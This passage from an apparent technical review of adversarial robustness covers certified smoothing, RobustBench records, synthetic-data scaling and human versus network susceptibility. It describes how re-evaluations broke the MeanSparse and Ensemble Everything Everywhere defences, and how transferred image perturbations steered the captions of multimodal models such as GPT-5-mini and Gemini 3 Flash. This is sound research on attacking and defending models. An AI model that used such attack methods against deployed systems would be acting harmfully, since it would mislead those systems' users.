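can change the result of the vote. Here p_A is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used earlier. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

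The proof for two classes asks how badly the original network could behave, given only that it labels 90% of the copies "cat". Moving the image by a distance t moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by t. The move does most harm if the network's boundary is flat and lies at right angles to it, in which case the share of "cat" votes falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ).

A move of 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the votes for "cat". A move of 0.64 could reduce the share to 50%, where the guarantee ends. The proof covers the worst possible network, so it holds for any architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

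Ford and colleagues had used nearly the same formula to predict how close a network's errors lie, but their prediction could fail for an individual photograph. Smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier so that its answer is a vote over the network's labels for noisy versions of the image. The network may mislabel a slightly altered copy of a photograph, but the vote is still correct if the network labels most noisy versions of that copy correctly.

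The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, which limits the radius. If the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "cat", then p_A is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.23. A larger radius requires more samples or more noise.

More noise also makes pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25 to certify 49% of images as correctly labelled within a radius of 0.5, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 3 they needed σ = 1, which lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%, and they could certify only 12% of images.

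A radius of 0.5 is larger than the average perturbation of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner used to fool Inception v3. But a perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels changes each colour value by a third of a level, while the usual L∞ limit for ImageNet is four levels.

Proofs for L∞ limits have another drawback, which is low accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, but its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. AutoAttack, the set of four searches described earlier, reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points.

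### The best results so far

The table gives the highest robust accuracies on RobustBench. The CIFAR figures come from an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, and the ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026.

| Dataset and L∞ limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Year of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 2023 |
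| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 2024 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, sorted into 100 classes. The best CIFAR-10 network from 2023 stands at 71.07%.

*VanillaBench* notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the list may miss later progress. For example, Wu and colleagues report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 for a large vision transformer. These results come from the team's own runs of AutoAttack and do not appear in the April copy of the list.

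Making a network more robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

The ImageNet record, held by MeanSparse, may be too high. MeanSparse is an extra step added to a trained robust network to remove small variations in its inner activations. It also seemed to set records on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 before evaluators attacked it with the method Athalye and colleagues had used against steps without a useful gradient.

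| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappeared, and the network ended up slightly worse than it started. The 62.12% figure on ImageNet comes from AutoAttack alone, and a similar re-evaluation might lower it too.

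### Synthetic images and larger networks

Much of the progress since 2020 has come from data. Schmidt and colleagues had proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Researchers now let an image generator learn from those 50,000 and produce millions more. RobustBench lists several networks that share one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, and differ in their training images:

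| Year | Synthetic images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Other parts of the training method also changed, so the data may not account for the whole gain. In a cleaner comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer for the same time and varied only the share of synthetic images. With no synthetic images, it was 77.2% accurate on unaltered images and 56.9% accurate under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine images in ten were synthetic, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on synthetic images alone worked almost as well.

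Increasing network size and training time helped less. The smaller transformer reached 71.3% accuracy against AutoAttack, a larger one reached 72.2%, and the smaller one reached 72.5% when trained three times as long. The 74.97% result required both the larger network and five times the usual training.

### Where the gains may stop

To find out how far this approach can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. One of them predicts the test loss as

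L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters stand for fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow. E remains however large both become. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The formulas were useful at ordinary scales, where they indicated that the previous record network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large on more images, which raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. With more computation, they set the record of 73.71%.

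Even with perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90% at very large scales. Reaching the study's estimate of human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Its record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The forecast therefore extends about a billionfold beyond the largest network Bartoldson and colleagues trained, and a small error in a fitted exponent would matter a great deal over that range. It also covers only one family of architectures and one training method. The transformer results suggest that a different design can do somewhat better, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better architectures and algorithms instead of more computation. The forecast is stronger evidence that present methods improve slowly than that 90% is a true ceiling.

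### What robust networks respond to

The gradient of an ordinary network's loss usually looks like noise when displayed as a picture, while a robust network's gradient looks more like the photograph itself. Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues report in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that the robust network's gradient is also much smaller and concentrated on the edges of objects. We would expect this if adversarial training removes the weight on faint patterns and leaves the weight on shapes that a small perturbation cannot reverse.

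To test whether small gradients and gradients concentrated on edges cause robustness or only accompany it, researchers trained networks to have these properties. On ImageNet, penalising the size of the gradients gave a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 56% for the best adversarial training, and needed only 60% of the computation. The penalty worked well in networks with smooth activation functions, including modern transformers. Encouraging the gradients to concentrate on edges, without penalising their size, also made networks significantly more robust, so robustness seems to depend on where in an image a network is sensitive as well as on how sensitive it is.

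As described earlier, robust networks can also turn noise or plain grey into recognisable pictures. But among CIFAR-10 classifiers, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* found this only in the few classes whose perceptual manifolds had the lowest dimension.

Recognisable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness, as a 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows. It feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes class scores from several layers, and combines them with a rule that ignores the highest scores for each class. Changing a blank image to raise its cat score produced cat-like features. The defence had a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, without any adversarial training.

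Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, suspected gradient masking, because the loss around an image was full of sharp spikes. They also built a version of the network in which every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found it only 60% of the time. They then strengthened the attack in stages:

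| Attack on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Perturbations made on a copy that simply averages the layers' scores | 32.6% |
| Gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. These figures are rough because they come from 100 test images, but the drop is far larger than the uncertainty. Every technique in the table already existed. The first version of the re-evaluation had a programming error that allowed perturbations up to ten times the limit. One of the defence's designers found the error, and the corrected attack still broke the defence.

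### Biased or fooled?

Experiments support a weaker claim than the one often made, that people are immune to adversarial examples. Interpreting these experiments requires separating two effects. A perturbation *biases* people if it shifts their answers slightly towards the class it was made for, and *fools* them if they name the wrong thing even after looking at the picture for as long as they like.

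Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that perturbations made for networks also bias people's choices when they compare altered pictures. Suppose 100 people see two pictures of the same vase, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and choose which looks more like a cat. Chance would give each picture about 50 votes. If 55 people choose the first, and the result holds up over many pairs, the perturbation has affected what people see, even though all 100 may still call both pictures a vase.

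Bartoldson and colleagues summarise work by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who used ordinary networks to make perturbations that fooled people only when they had limited time to classify the images. With more time, most viewers would correct the mistake. An ordinary network can't correct itself by looking longer, because it gives the same answer each time it processes the same file.

Gaziv and colleagues (2023), however, found that perturbations with a small L2 length could fool people on detailed ImageNet photographs, and that people were easier to fool when the attacked network had been made robust. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, extra time may not help with these images. This fits the gradients of robust networks. To change a robust network's answer, an attacker has to add or remove something shaped like an object, and people notice shapes too.

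### When the true label no longer fits

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether this explains the plateau near 90%. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled all of these altered images, marked each answer as high or low confidence, and then labelled the originals. A fourth participant, GPT-4, labelled the altered images.

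The three people's average accuracy was 64% on the altered images, 25% lower than on the originals, and each person did at least 21% worse. If they had classified all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the scaling formulas predict.

The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the perturbation had made the image look something like a different animal. The rest showed nothing clear. At 32 × 32 pixels, a change of 8 levels in every value is evidently enough to make some pictures of horses no longer look like horses.

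Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. It also raises the human estimate to 96.46%, but part of that increase is guaranteed because the researchers kept only images that participants had recognised. With or without the invalid images, the network is about 17 points behind people.

The study was small, and its participants knew its purpose. They also saw the altered images first, so some familiarity may have helped them with the originals and enlarged the difference. The most important limit, which the researchers point out themselves, is that the perturbations were aimed at the network. The figure of 90.46% estimates how often the true class is still visible. It does not measure how people would do against an attack aimed at human vision, because nobody can compute the gradients needed to run PGD on a person. The two robust accuracies therefore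 measure different things, and part of the human advantage may come from the attack not being designed to fool people.

Even so, changes of one or two levels are enough to mislead an ordinary network on almost any photograph, and people showed nothing close to that sensitivity in the experiments.

### Current multimodal models

GPT-4, which accepts both pictures and text, recognised 44% of the 2,629 altered images, about 20 percentage points less than the people did. It did worse even though models of its kind have learned from far more images than any CIFAR-10 classifier, and the perturbations were made for a quite different network.

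Newer models resist some transferred perturbations better but remain vulnerable. In the 2026 tests described earlier, perturbations made on other networks still steered the captions of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash for at least a third of images. The attackers did not have these models' weights, so their success rates are lower bounds on what someone with the weights could achieve. A CIFAR-10 network would likewise look more robust in a transfer test than under PGD.

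Models do worse in tests where the attacker has access to the weights. In the LLaVA tests described earlier, small changes to the image eliminated most of the model's caption score, but with an adversarially trained image network it kept more than half. LLaVA is smaller and older than the commercial models, so its scores can't be used to estimate theirs. But the tests show that attaching a language model to an ordinary image network doesn't remove the weakness, and that adversarial training still prevents a good part of the loss.
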